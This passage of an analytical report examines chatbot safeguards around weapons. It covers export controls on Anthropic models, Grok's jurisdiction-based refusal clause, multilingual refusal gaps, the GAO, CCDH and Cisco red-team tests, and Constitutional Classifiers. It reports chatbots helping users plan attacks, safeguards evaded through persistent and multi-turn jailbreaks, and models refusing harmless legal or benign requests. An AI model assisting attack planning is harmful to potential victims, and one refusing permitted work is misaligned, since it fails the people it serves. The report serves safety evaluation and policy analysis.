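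Anthropic's own statements had also supported the government's case. It had called an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for general release, and it promoted Fable 5 partly on the strength of the barriers between users and Mythos's abilities. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) cites a security researcher's remark that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition can expect a government to believe it eventually. Even a bypass that reveals only minor things today is some evidence that the barriers have gaps.

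The argument for acting first explains a short suspension better than one this broad. If the worry was a hostile intelligence service, it is hard to see why British hospitals or Anthropic's Canadian engineers also had to lose access. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible concern about a group linked to China, but cites only anonymous sources for it.

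Some observers suspected another motive. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms allowing any lawful use. In March, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities. However, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

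#### The legal objections

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter. Commerce can send one to tell a company that a particular transaction needs a licence because of how someone might use the item, even if the item normally wouldn't need one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of software that could help a foreign buyer develop a missile. Such letters usually name particular customers, often Chinese buyers of chip-making equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

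The letter became public on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One covers military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied it to foreigners of every nationality and didn't say which military intelligence uses the models would serve. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act, permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

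The more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export. A deemed export requires a *release* of technology or source code. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets a reply, but never sees the model's parameters or code. Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls do not cover it.

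Commerce's best reply is probably that enough access to a model amounts to a release of the technology, because a competitor can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do it. The essay responds by comparing access to a model with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The EAR excludes object code from its definition of a deemed export, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to something like the source code. The essay argues that if this possibility doesn't make object code a controlled release, distillation shouldn't make access to a model one.

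These objections are much weaker for Anthropic's own staff, because an employee who works directly with the parameters has access to the technology itself. The law therefore fits staff best, but the order may also have done the most harm by restricting them. As Rozenshtein observes, it could have kept some of the researchers most needed to fix the safeguards away from the model.

Rozenshtein thought the order had a plausible legal basis, but wrote the day before the letter became public. One theory was that some of the models' *answers* might count as technology under the EAR, if they contained information necessary to develop or use controlled hacking tools. This is close to the Institute's argument about technical data, and it avoids the dispute about access, because a model plainly releases its answers to the user. The letter didn't use this theory. It named the two models but no category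 of answer, so it didn't resolve the Institute's question.

Others objected to the way the government had acted. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, argued that the Commerce letter imposed such licensing ten days later, with less process. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the controls and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

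Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that access to a model is not a release. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later.

#### How access returned

Commerce first relaxed the controls on 26 June, when a second letter from Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, those organisations' foreign employees and its own, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June, after 18 days of controls, Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July.

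In exchange, according to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious use of its models, to search for security weaknesses and fix them, and to work on standards for later models. It also offered officials earlier access to its most capable models for testing. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. The company says that government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which, if true, makes the original danger harder to understand.

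HSF Kramer notes that in the same weeks Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about users' citizenship and nationality. A company with reliable records of this kind could keep serving Americans while it disputed a similar order. It could also include each user's citizenship or nationality in the system prompt, but the model would still have to determine whether a particular paragraph about radar was technical data.

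## Local law and less-used languages

Weapons law varies by place, much as export law varies by recipient. An item that adults may freely own in one US state can be illegal in another state or abroad. A chatbot serves people in all these places, and its instructions may not specify which law applies.

### A clause in Grok's instructions

GitHub user pre63 posted a copy of a Grok 4 system prompt that names a country in *Safety Instructions*. The prompt tells Grok not to help people who clearly intend to produce, modify or distribute "illegal weapons or explosives that are illegal in all US jurisdictions".

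xAI publishes Grok's system prompts on GitHub, including text it adds for customers who use the programming interface, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). An Ars Technica reporter, Belanger, in *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*, quotes other lines of the same instructions from xAI's repository, and they match the copy. Belanger doesn't quote the weapons line, so its exact wording rests on the copy.

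The clause mainly affects conventional weapons and explosives. Separate lines forbid help with CBRN weapons, violent crimes and terrorist acts, with no mention of jurisdiction. For general questions about a forbidden activity, the prompt instructs the model to give a high-level answer without details someone could act on.

The word "all" makes the clause very permissive. If $B_j$ is the set of weapons that are illegal in jurisdiction $j$, the clause covers only

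$$B_1 \cap B_2 \cap \dots \cap B_n$$

which is the set of weapons illegal in every one of the $n$ US jurisdictions. A single permissive state is enough to take a weapon off the list. Suppose that an item is lawful in state A but illegal in state B and in country C, and that a user in each place openly asks for help making it. The table compares the clause with three other possible rules.

| What the rule forbids | User in state A | User in state B | User in country C |
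|---|---|---|---|
| Items illegal in all US jurisdictions | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Items illegal where the user is | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| Items illegal anywhere | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| All weapons | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Grok might still refuse because of another instruction or its training, but this clause gives it no reason to. If it complied, users in state B and country C would get help doing something their own law forbids.

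The clause also requires a lot of legal knowledge. A federal ban applies in every state, so for some weapons one fact settles the matter. For the rest, the model would need to know the law in 50 states, the District of Columbia and five inhabited territories. If it had an independent 98% chance of being right about each, its chance of being right about all 56 would be

$$0.98^{56} \approx 0.32$$

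or 32%. A model's mistakes wouldn't really be independent, and it probably doesn't go through the states one by one. But a single false belief about a permissive state would be enough to lift the ban. Licences complicate matters further, because many weapons are legal only for people who hold one, and the clause doesn't mention them.

The phrase "illegal in all US jurisdictions" may apply only to the explosives, since "Illegal weapons … that are illegal" would be redundant. On that reading, the ban on weapons would be broader, but it would no longer be clear whose law makes a weapon illegal.

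The same list forbids help with producing or distributing drugs in the US federal government's strictest category, but exempts those approved for therapeutic use, giving cannabis as an example. The exemption would apply even to a user in a country that bans cannabis. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*, the consumer terms on xAI's website, require users to comply with all applicable laws. Users' obligations therefore depend on where they live, but parts of Grok's refusal policy follow only US law.

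A later copy of the prompt, Mintlify's *Grok 4.1 Beta*, omits the US test and includes a rule against assisting users who are clearly trying to engage in "criminal activity". xAI also described Grok 4.1's policy as refusing requests with a clear intent to violate the law. Neither wording specifies a country, so the model has to choose which country's law to apply, or refuse without choosing.

OpenAI's policy avoids the problem by banning all weapons, whether or not they are legal. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a data set and list of risk categories for safety filters, takes an approach closer to Grok 4.1's and leaves the problem open. Its weapons rules prohibit help with "firearm or illegal weapons crimes" but don't name a country.

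Outsiders can't easily check whether other chatbots have a clause like Grok's. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic published prompts for its Claude apps, but that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published none for their leading systems. A European Union code of practice calls for signatories to report their system prompts and the topics their models should refuse.

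### Which country a chatbot assumes

*SafeWorld* (2024) tested models on local norms. It divided safety into a cultural part, about local customs, and a legal part, about local policies, and used a database of these norms to generate four types of question. Under this definition, the same answer can be safe in one country and unsafe in another.

A model can apply local law only if it correctly identifies the country the user means. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) notes that most earlier studies of legal assistance started from a known jurisdiction. Its audit left models to infer the jurisdiction and found that their inferences depended on the language of the question. These inferences could be wrong even when the rest of the answer was fluent and plausible. Language is a poor guide because a question in German might come from Germany, Austria or Switzerland, or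 from a German speaker in Texas.

*WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer requests for information, gives an answer a score of 0 if the user's country is unknown and the answer presents US laws, regulators, institutions or dollar figures as though they applied everywhere. An answer scores 1 if it labels the US material as specific to the United States, correctly applies the law of another country that the user has indicated, or covers something universal, such as mathematics.

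By this standard, Grok would score 0 if it told an unidentified user that a weapon was legal because some US state allowed it, and 1 if it added that the law was different elsewhere. This caveat works well when someone asks whether they may own an item, but it does little when someone asks how to make one, because the instructions work just as well with a legal warning attached.

### The same instruction in three languages

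A model can also respond differently to the same instruction in different languages. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) describes a test of four small models on 30 real legal documents in English, French and German. The researchers gave the models each document with and without an opening text that referred to a supreme court, and counted the refusals. Lawyers would want the models to process these documents, so a refusal was usually a mistake.

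With the opening text, Llama 3.1's refusals rose from 3 to 16 in English, but only from 2 to 3 in French and from 3 to 4 in German. Apertus, a Swiss model, went from 0 to 5 in French. The other two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, hardly refused anything. On a separate set of harmless requests that sound risky, the text had a strong effect on Apertus in French and almost none in German. The researchers read the German answers to check for refusals their keyword search had missed, and found that the model had complied.

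With only 30 documents, the change from 0 to 5 could be chance, though the change from 3 to 16 is hard to explain that way. The weaker effect in German was a good result here because the refusals were mistakes. But a protective system prompt also works by making refusals more likely, so this test suggests that a developer who adjusts one in English can't assume it will be as strong in German. French and German both have plenty of training text, and languages with much less might show larger differences.

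The Apertus developers published broader multilingual results in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces Apertus 1.5, two models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from a public project led by two Swiss universities and a national computing centre. The first generation was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. The table shows how often these and other models produced toxic text, such as abuse, in an English test and a multilingual one.

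| Model | English test (%) | Multilingual test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 0.2 | 4.7 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.5 | 7.9 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.1 | 6.3 |

All seven models did worse on the multilingual test. The two tests use different prompts, so language may not explain the whole gap, and they measure toxicity rather than whether a model gives out weapons information. The change between generations of Apertus is more informative because it compares results on the same tests. The multilingual rate rose by more than three percentage points at both sizes, while the English rate rose by 0.3, so a developer who looked only at the English results would have missed most of the change.

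A model can also become more capable in a less-used language without becoming better at refusing in it. Targeted training raised human ratings of the smaller Apertus model's translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, from 51.8 to 77.1 out of 100. If refusal training doesn't keep up with such gains, they create the mismatch between ability and safety training that *Jailbroken* described.

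Some safety training may carry over from one language to another. When researchers suppressed the internal signals that Apertus uses for a related major language, its translations involving Galician and Afrikaans got worse. Suppressing the smaller language's signals had almost no effect on the major one. If the model recognises hazards in a similar way, refusal training in Spanish or Portuguese would partly work in Galician too. A language with no well-covered relative would benefit less. The experiment tested translation, so applying its results to refusals is only a guess.

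### Two failures that look alike

A model that answers a weapons question in a less-used language may have failed to recognise the hazard, or it may have recognised it but applied the wrong country's rule. More training examples of hazardous questions in that language could fix the first failure but would do little for the second.

Suppose a model recognises 95% of hazardous questions in English and 60% in a less-used language, and applies the right country's rule to 90% of those it recognises. (These numbers are invented.) If the right rule always requires a refusal, the model refuses 86% of the questions in English and 54% in the other language. Perfect legal knowledge would raise the 54% only to 60%, whereas recognising hazards as well as it does in English would raise it to 86%.

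If a model refuses more often in German than in English, it might be better at recognizing dangerous questions in German, or it might be responding as if German law applied. A test that only translates its questions can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could separate them by asking each question in several languages while naming the same country, then asking it in one language while naming several countries. They would also need to include less-used languages, unlike xAI's refusal test, which uses only six major ones.

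### The Apertus weapons assessment

Anyone can download Apertus and remove its refusal training, so the Apertus team (Xu and colleagues) based its release decision on how useful the models would be for harmful purposes without that training. The team made a version of each candidate model with refusal removed and gave outside evaluators access to it. Testers examined the candidates by hand on subjects including CBRN weapons, explosives and dual-use topics.

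A single risk that was both likely and severe could block the release. The team released both models, so it evidently found no such risk. It doesn't publish the detailed criteria, because they could help malicious users, but it offers its review on request.

This approach makes differences between languages less important. If a model can't give meaningful help with a weapon even after someone removes its refusals, refusing less often in Romansh adds little danger. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) makes a related exception for information that is already easy to find, including through an internet search.

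The refusal results show why the Apertus team would want another line of defence. The smaller model gave harmful answers to 1.3% of plain requests, but to 31.5% of requests that included an attack written by a person. It also refused 81.5% of a difficult set of mostly harmless requests, up from 3.6% before the later stages of training. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, so the rate of mistaken refusals is lower than 81.5%. Xu and colleagues describe limited capability as the main defence against misuse, ahead of safety training.

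Limited capability wouldn't be a safeguard for the OpenAI and xAI models that outscore human experts on practical virology. Those companies need refusals and filters that work in every language their models handle well.

### One global rule or many local ones

A single global rule makes the most sense for weapons that could kill large numbers of people. A procedure for growing a dangerous pathogen works the same way in every country, and local permission to discuss it wouldn't make it safer. A global rule also doesn't depend on where users claim to be, and the developer can test one policy instead of nearly 200 national ones.

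Deciding how strict the global rule should be for ordinary weapons is difficult. A rule against helping with anything that is illegal anywhere would deny help to hunters, sport shooters and licensed manufacturers in places where their activities are legal. Grok 4's clause went to the other extreme and applied the standard of the most permissive US state to everyone.

Under local rules, each country's own decisions would apply to its residents, and users would get more accurate information about what they may do. A developer could put a user's approximate location in the system prompt, which is much easier than establishing citizenship for export control. But people can disguise their location, and the model would still need current information about the relevant law.

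The two approaches can work together if local law only adds restrictions. Let $G$ be the set of weapons for which the developer refuses detailed help everywhere, and $B_c$ the set that is illegal in the user's country or state $c$. The model would refuse detailed help with anything in

$$G \cup B_c$$

A permissive local law could then never remove a global restriction, and a hunter would lose help only with items that were illegal locally. If the model didn't know the user's location, it could apply the global rule and warn that local law might be stricter.

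This arrangement has a drawback, because some local laws are unjust. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) report in *Blind Refusal* that models already tend to defend rules too readily. They asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were absurd, unjust or otherwise had no good claim to be obeyed. The models refused 75.4% of 14,650 requests, even when helping posed no separate safety risk. The models also discussed the problem with the rule in 57.5% of cases, so in at least about a third of cases they must have acknowledged the problem and still refused. If developers taught models to follow every local ban, a government could restrict what its citizens learn from a chatbot by passing a law. Limiting the local additions to weapons would reduce that risk, though a government could still define "weapon" very broadly.

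## Covert and independent tests of public chatbots

Developers usually test refusals by sending a model a prepared list of questions. The public uses finished products, which may add a system prompt, filters and account monitoring to the model. A determined user can also keep asking for hours. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, covertly tested four of these products.

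GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), made public on 18 November, reports that GAO staff got feasible information for planning and carrying out an attack from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, in less than 12 hours each. Safeguards on every platform refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but the staff got past them all with common techniques.

### Two bomb plans and two attacks on the grid

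GAO worked with experts to choose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. It randomly assigned each of the four most-used platforms as of April 2026 to one of the scenarios. GAO labeled the platforms A to D in its results, so readers can't match the results to a particular company's product.

Two platforms gave information on building and detonating a bomb, and each proposed a specific building, date and time. The other two picked out electrical substations as targets, one for a drone attack and the other for an attack with firearms. They were less specific about timing, and one suggested only a season.

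GAO's test involved conventional weapons, which published refusal tests mostly neglect in favour of CBRN. Only part of what GAO obtained is hazardous technical information. Instructions for building a bomb qualify, but choosing a target and a date is attack planning, which a model could help with even if it never explained how to make anything. The grid plans were mostly attack planning, since according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), they named drones and firearms that a person could acquire.

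### How GAO judged feasibility

GAO consulted experts on which parts of the plans it could check safely, then checked them through research, surveillance and interviews. ABC News reports that it consulted the commander of a big-city bomb squad. Investigators also visited sites and found mistakes in the plans. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) describes one plan that put roads in the wrong place and another that overlooked high walls around the targets. GAO still judged all four plans sufficient for an attack.

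That judgement is better than a language model's grade, but it is still an opinion about the parts of a plan that someone could safely check. Research, surveillance and interviews can't show whether a device built from the instructions would work. An expert may also unknowingly fill a gap in the instructions that would stop a novice.

GAO says on the web page for *Artificial Intelligence* that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms assembled it into viable plans within hours, when the agency would expect the work to take weeks or months. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that everything a chatbot provides is already on the internet. It would be stronger if GAO's four tests had included a second group of testers who did the same task with only a search engine. Without that group, the tests can't measure how much time the chatbots saved.

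They also don't show how often real attackers succeed this way. ABC News reports that Anthropic disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model. The article doesn't explain whether refusals or engineering difficulties stopped them.

### One attempt per platform

GAO tested each platform once. If a platform gives way in a share $p$ of attempts like GAO's, a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$. By the usual 5% standard, one successful attempt therefore rules out only values of $p$ below 5%. A platform that refused nine in ten such attempts would still have had a 10% chance of giving way in GAO's test.

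The four results are more informative together. If all four platforms had the same $p$, the chance that all of them would fail is $p^4$, and

$$p^4 < 0.05 \quad \text{when} \quad p < 0.47$$

So a determined tester probably succeeds about half the time or more, on average, with these two scenarios. GAO did not name the platforms, and the results can't be used to rank them because each faced only one of the two tasks.

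A tester could also send many prompts in one attempt. Sending one every three minutes for 12 hours would make 240, so even a small chance of a forbidden answer to each prompt could make getting at least one nearly certain. A whole plan takes more than one such answer, and GAO warns that the time needed depends on the topic and the user's experience. Still, a product can fail a test like this even if its model refuses nearly every plain request, as Grok 4.20 did in xAI's own tests that April.

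### What the companies said

None of the four companies rejected the findings outright. Mascaro reports that Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it couldn't verify GAO's results. According to ABC News, GAO had redacted the details to prevent misuse and shared its findings with companies that asked, so Anthropic presumably wanted more than it received. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond and acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI said it was working to improve safety with each release.

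Google's objection is partly valid. Seven months passed between April and publication, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now resists attacks that nearly always worked on its predecessor, at least in biology. But the companies have published no comparable results for homemade explosives, and a general assurance that safeguards have improved is hard to check.

GAO's report ends with concluding observations and has no recommendations section. The agency believes that the technology can be dangerous in its current state and that its misuse is a growing risk. Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked for the investigation, will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January and plans to devote one of its first hearings to AI risks, according to Mascaro.

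### Ten chatbots that nobody tried to trick

GAO's staff tried to defeat the safeguards. A few months earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and CNN had tested how chatbots respond when a user who seems to be planning violence simply asks for help. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that in November and December 2025, researchers opened accounts posing as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings.

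According to CCDH's own summary in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, eight of the ten chatbots regularly helped users. *Study*, a short article on the website AI Productivity, reports that 75.8% of the 720 responses contained assistance that the user could act on and 18.9% were direct refusals.

| Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Helped in 100% of responses |
| Meta AI | Helped in 97% |
| ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI, Replika | Regularly willing to help |
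| Snapchat My AI | Refused more than half the time |
| Claude | Refused more than half the time and discouraged violence in 76% of responses |

The figure for discouragement comes from Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. If each chatbot gave 72 of the 720 responses, Claude and My AI each helped at most 35 times, so the totals imply that the other eight helped in at least 82% of their responses on average.

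These rates are far worse than those in the humanitarian law study, where eight models refused at least 88% of blatant requests. One likely reason is that many of the questions were harmless on their own. ChatGPT gave a supposed school shooter campus maps, which anyone might want. DeepSeek gave advice on long-range rifles and ended with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" To refuse such questions, a model has to connect them with what the user has revealed about his intentions.

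The failures are more serious in one way because these users revealed their purpose. The ChatGPT result suggests that the model either didn't treat the user's signals as open intent or didn't follow OpenAI's stricter rule for people who openly want to hurt others.

The 75.8% figure does not measure how often chatbots give out weapons-related technical information, because it counts maps the same as advice on weapons. Its source, CCDH, also has a cause to promote. Ars Technica's *"Use a gun" or "beat the crap out of him"* (2026) identifies CCDH as an advocacy group and notes that several of the companies say they have improved their chatbots since the tests.

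The scenarios covered both the United States and the European Union, where gun ownership laws are often much stricter. The headline rates combine the two, so they can't show whether location made a difference. If the responses were split evenly between the two locations, the full study could detect a gap of about six percentage points, but a gap for a single chatbot would have to be around 20 points to distinguish it from chance.

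CCDH also points to a failure that refusal rates don't measure. Months before a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI's staff flagged the shooter's account and the company banned it, but OpenAI didn't alert the police. GAO listed account suspensions among the safeguards that its staff overcame, and a suspension may do little to stop a person who is already planning violence.

### Cisco's tests of 15 models

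Cisco, a maker of networking and security equipment, ran a much larger set of tests. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared how 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI handled single hostile prompts and conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The conversations totaled 1,456 and contained 6,986 attacks.

Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. The table gives both rates for four of the models.

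| Model | Single prompts (%) | Conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 performed almost the same on single prompts, but attacks in conversation succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models in conversation, despite a poor score on single prompts. With 2,006 single prompts per model and about 97 conversations, the two tests can't have covered the same requests one for one, so some of these gaps may come from differences in subject matter rather than the attacker's persistence.

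Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest rate, 88.30%, with reasoning switched off. Switching it on cut the rate to 43.47%. The benefit was large here, although reasoning had inconsistent effects on refusals in Shanghai AI Lab's chemistry tests. A business that turns reasoning off to save money may not know how much protection it is losing.

The margins of error are probably wider than they would be if every attack were independent, because each conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average, and attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. For GPT-5.4, treating attacks as independent gives a margin of about four percentage points either way, while counting only conversations gives nearly nine. The gaps between Gemini or Grok and the Claude models are far too big for this to matter, but it could change the order of models with similar scores.

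For someone who keeps trying, the rates per attack are also too flattering. If the 4.8 attacks in a conversation were independent, even the lowest rate would mean at least one success in

$$1 - (1-0.0789)^{4.8} \approx 0.33$$

or a third of conversations. Since they aren't fully independent, the true share is probably lower.

The tests behind these figures covered harm in general, so none of the figures is a rate for weapons questions. Among single prompts, the weakest areas included hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* puts the 88% in a headline about biological weapons. The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. This shows that the chatbots can give out such information, but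 the range from 8% to 88% comes from the broader test.

Cisco has a commercial interest in the result. In its summary, its researchers conclude that protection has to move outside the model, and they say the findings should inform products such as Cisco AI Defense, which the company sells. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Conley and Chang are open about the limits of the test. They also propose that businesses review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, but that rule would flag Nova 2 Lite, which did best in conversation, and pass a model that did equally badly on both tests.

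### Three designs compared

| Test | Who asked | What counted as failure | Evasion used | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Federal investigators, once per product | Information judged sufficient for an attack | Yes | A determined person can get a feasible plan from leading products |
| CCDH and CNN | Researchers posing as 13-year-old boys | Help that the user could act on | No | Most of the ten products helped apparent attackers who simply asked |
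| Cisco | Security researchers with a fixed set of attacks | A successful attack on any harmful subject | Yes | Some models resist persistent attacks much better than others |

Differences in test design explain some apparently conflicting results. Cisco found that GPT-5.4 withstood about 97% of single hostile prompts, while CCDH found that ChatGPT regularly helped an apparent attacker. The two studies may have tested different versions, but they also set different tasks. Hostile prompts usually ask for something forbidden, unlike a request for a map. Claude did comparatively well in both studies, which is better evidence than either result alone, though GAO still obtained an attack plan from it.

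The tests also provide different evidence about Cisco's argument for protection outside the model. Conley and Chang tested models without the system prompts and content filters of finished products, so their results can't show how much those layers help. GAO tested finished products, with whatever outer safeguards the companies had in place, and they failed too. But GAO asked about bombs, drones and firearms, while the filters that developers describe in most detail look for biological and chemical weapons, so the failures are less damaging to the case for filters than they may seem.

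## What separate filters and cleaned training data add

Anthropic has published detailed measurements for filters aimed at CBRN weapons, a subject that GAO's scenarios did not cover. Another group has tried removing hazardous text from a model's training data. Neither method relies on the model to refuse, so the results give some idea of how much refusal training fails to prevent.

### From a written list to a filter

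Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to block universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. They argue that a novice trying to build a weapon needs detailed, correct answers to many questions and usually can't check them. An attack that works only occasionally is much less useful to a novice than one that works reliably.

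The researchers start with a constitution, a list in plain English of what the filter should block and what it should allow. Under their published example, which covers chemical weapons, the filter should block help with acquiring, making, formulating or delivering any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's most restricted list, and help with evading controls on chemicals in Schedules 1 and 2. It should allow school chemistry, common medicines, cooking, batteries and dozens of other subjects.

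A language model without refusal training then writes questions and answers for each category. Software translates, rewords and disguises the examples to add variety. The researchers mix in ordinary questions and answers and fine-tune two more language models on the whole collection to serve as the classifiers. Because a model writes the examples, the researchers can change the list and produce a new training set without collecting anything by hand.

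One classifier reads what the user sends. The other reads the answer while the main model is writing it, and after each fragment it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If $s_\tau$ is the estimate after fragment $\tau$ and $\theta$ is a threshold that the developer chooses, the system cuts the answer off at the first position $T$ where

$$\max_{\tau \le T} s_\tau > \theta$$

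The maximum never falls, so harmless text later in the answer can't cancel an earlier alarm.

Qi and colleagues found that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. The second classifier makes up for this weakness because it can stop an answer at any point, though not always soon enough. In about 1.2% of 10,000 automated attacks, the user would have seen something harmful before the classifier stopped the answer.

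Sharma and colleagues also found signs that more refusal training would be a poor substitute for separate classifiers. When they trained a model on attacks that had succeeded, the improvement didn't carry over reliably to other settings, such as from prose to code. Classifiers built from refusal-trained models also did worse than those built from models trained only on general text. The researchers suspect that refusal training had taught the models a cruder idea of harm, for example that any discussion of explosives is dangerous. Written instructions were less effective than classifier training too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told in a prompt what to look for, did worse than classifiers trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

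### Attack success rates with and without the filter

Anthropic tested an early version, with a list covering CBRN weapons, by offering up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten forbidden questions. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours trying, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

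None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best participant succeeded on six across all their reports. One report seemed to succeed completely, but a programming error had let a little text through after the classifier flagged it.

This is a strong result, but the early version of the filter was too restrictive to use because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. The researchers then built a less restrictive version for chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks. The table gives attack success rates for the early version on a sample of the paid participants' prompts, and for the later version on the automated attacks.

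| Safeguards | Participants' prompts, early classifiers (%) | Automated attacks, later classifiers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 16 | near 100, by selection |
| Refusal training | about 14 | 86 |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2 | Not reported |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5 | under 5 |

The first column of results starts low, probably because participants often changed a question so much that even an unguarded model's answer lacked the forbidden information. The second column starts near 100% because the researchers kept only attacks that worked on a model without refusal training.

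Despite this difference, refusal training performed similarly in both tests. It stopped roughly one in eight of the otherwise successful attacks in the first and one in seven in the second. The classifiers then stopped about 95% of the rest. Refusal training does much better on plain requests than on these attacks. The tested models date from 2024, and OpenAI's biology results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that training alone can now resist far more attacks than it could then.

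Anthropic also made an improved version for the full CBRN list. It refused about 1.7% of harmless traffic and did even better than the early version on the participants' prompts. But nobody had written those prompts to defeat it, so this is weaker evidence than the original contest.

To estimate what such a filter does to a whole weapons project, Sharma and colleagues imagine a process with 50 steps, all of which must succeed. With an unguarded model, each step has a 95% chance. With the filter, they assume that an attacker gets full detail 60% of the time, and otherwise gets partial detail that gives a 50% chance. The average chance per step is then 77%, and the filter lowers the chance of finishing by a factor of

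$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.77}\right)^{50} \approx 36{,}000$$

The researchers estimate that the filter reduces the chance of success by a factor of about 100,000. This figure depends heavily on the number of steps. For a process with three steps, the same assumptions give a factor of only 1.9, so a filter that lets this much through would do little against a simple poison. The calculation also assumes that a failed step ends the project, but a real person can often tell that something went wrong and ask again. The researchers acknowledge this and offer the model only as an illustration.

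### What the list leaves out

A classifier trained from a list can only be relied on for what the list covers. The chemical weapons constitution classes bombs, homemade guns, targeting systems for assassinations and the evasion of export controls as *harmless*. It includes them because the classifier's only job was to find chemical weapons, and it did that job worse when the researchers left such examples out of its training. But the training also taught it to let those subjects through. Unless another filter covers them, the model's own refusals are the only safeguard for these subjects, which include the bombs and firearms that GAO's investigators asked about.

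The rules can also leave gaps within a subject they cover. The main rule covers Schedule 1 chemicals, but chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War, isn't on any of the treaty's schedules because industry needs so much of it. A classifier may well generalise from listed chemicals to unlisted ones, especially since the instruction given with each conversation covers chemical weapons in general, but the published results don't show how well it does so.

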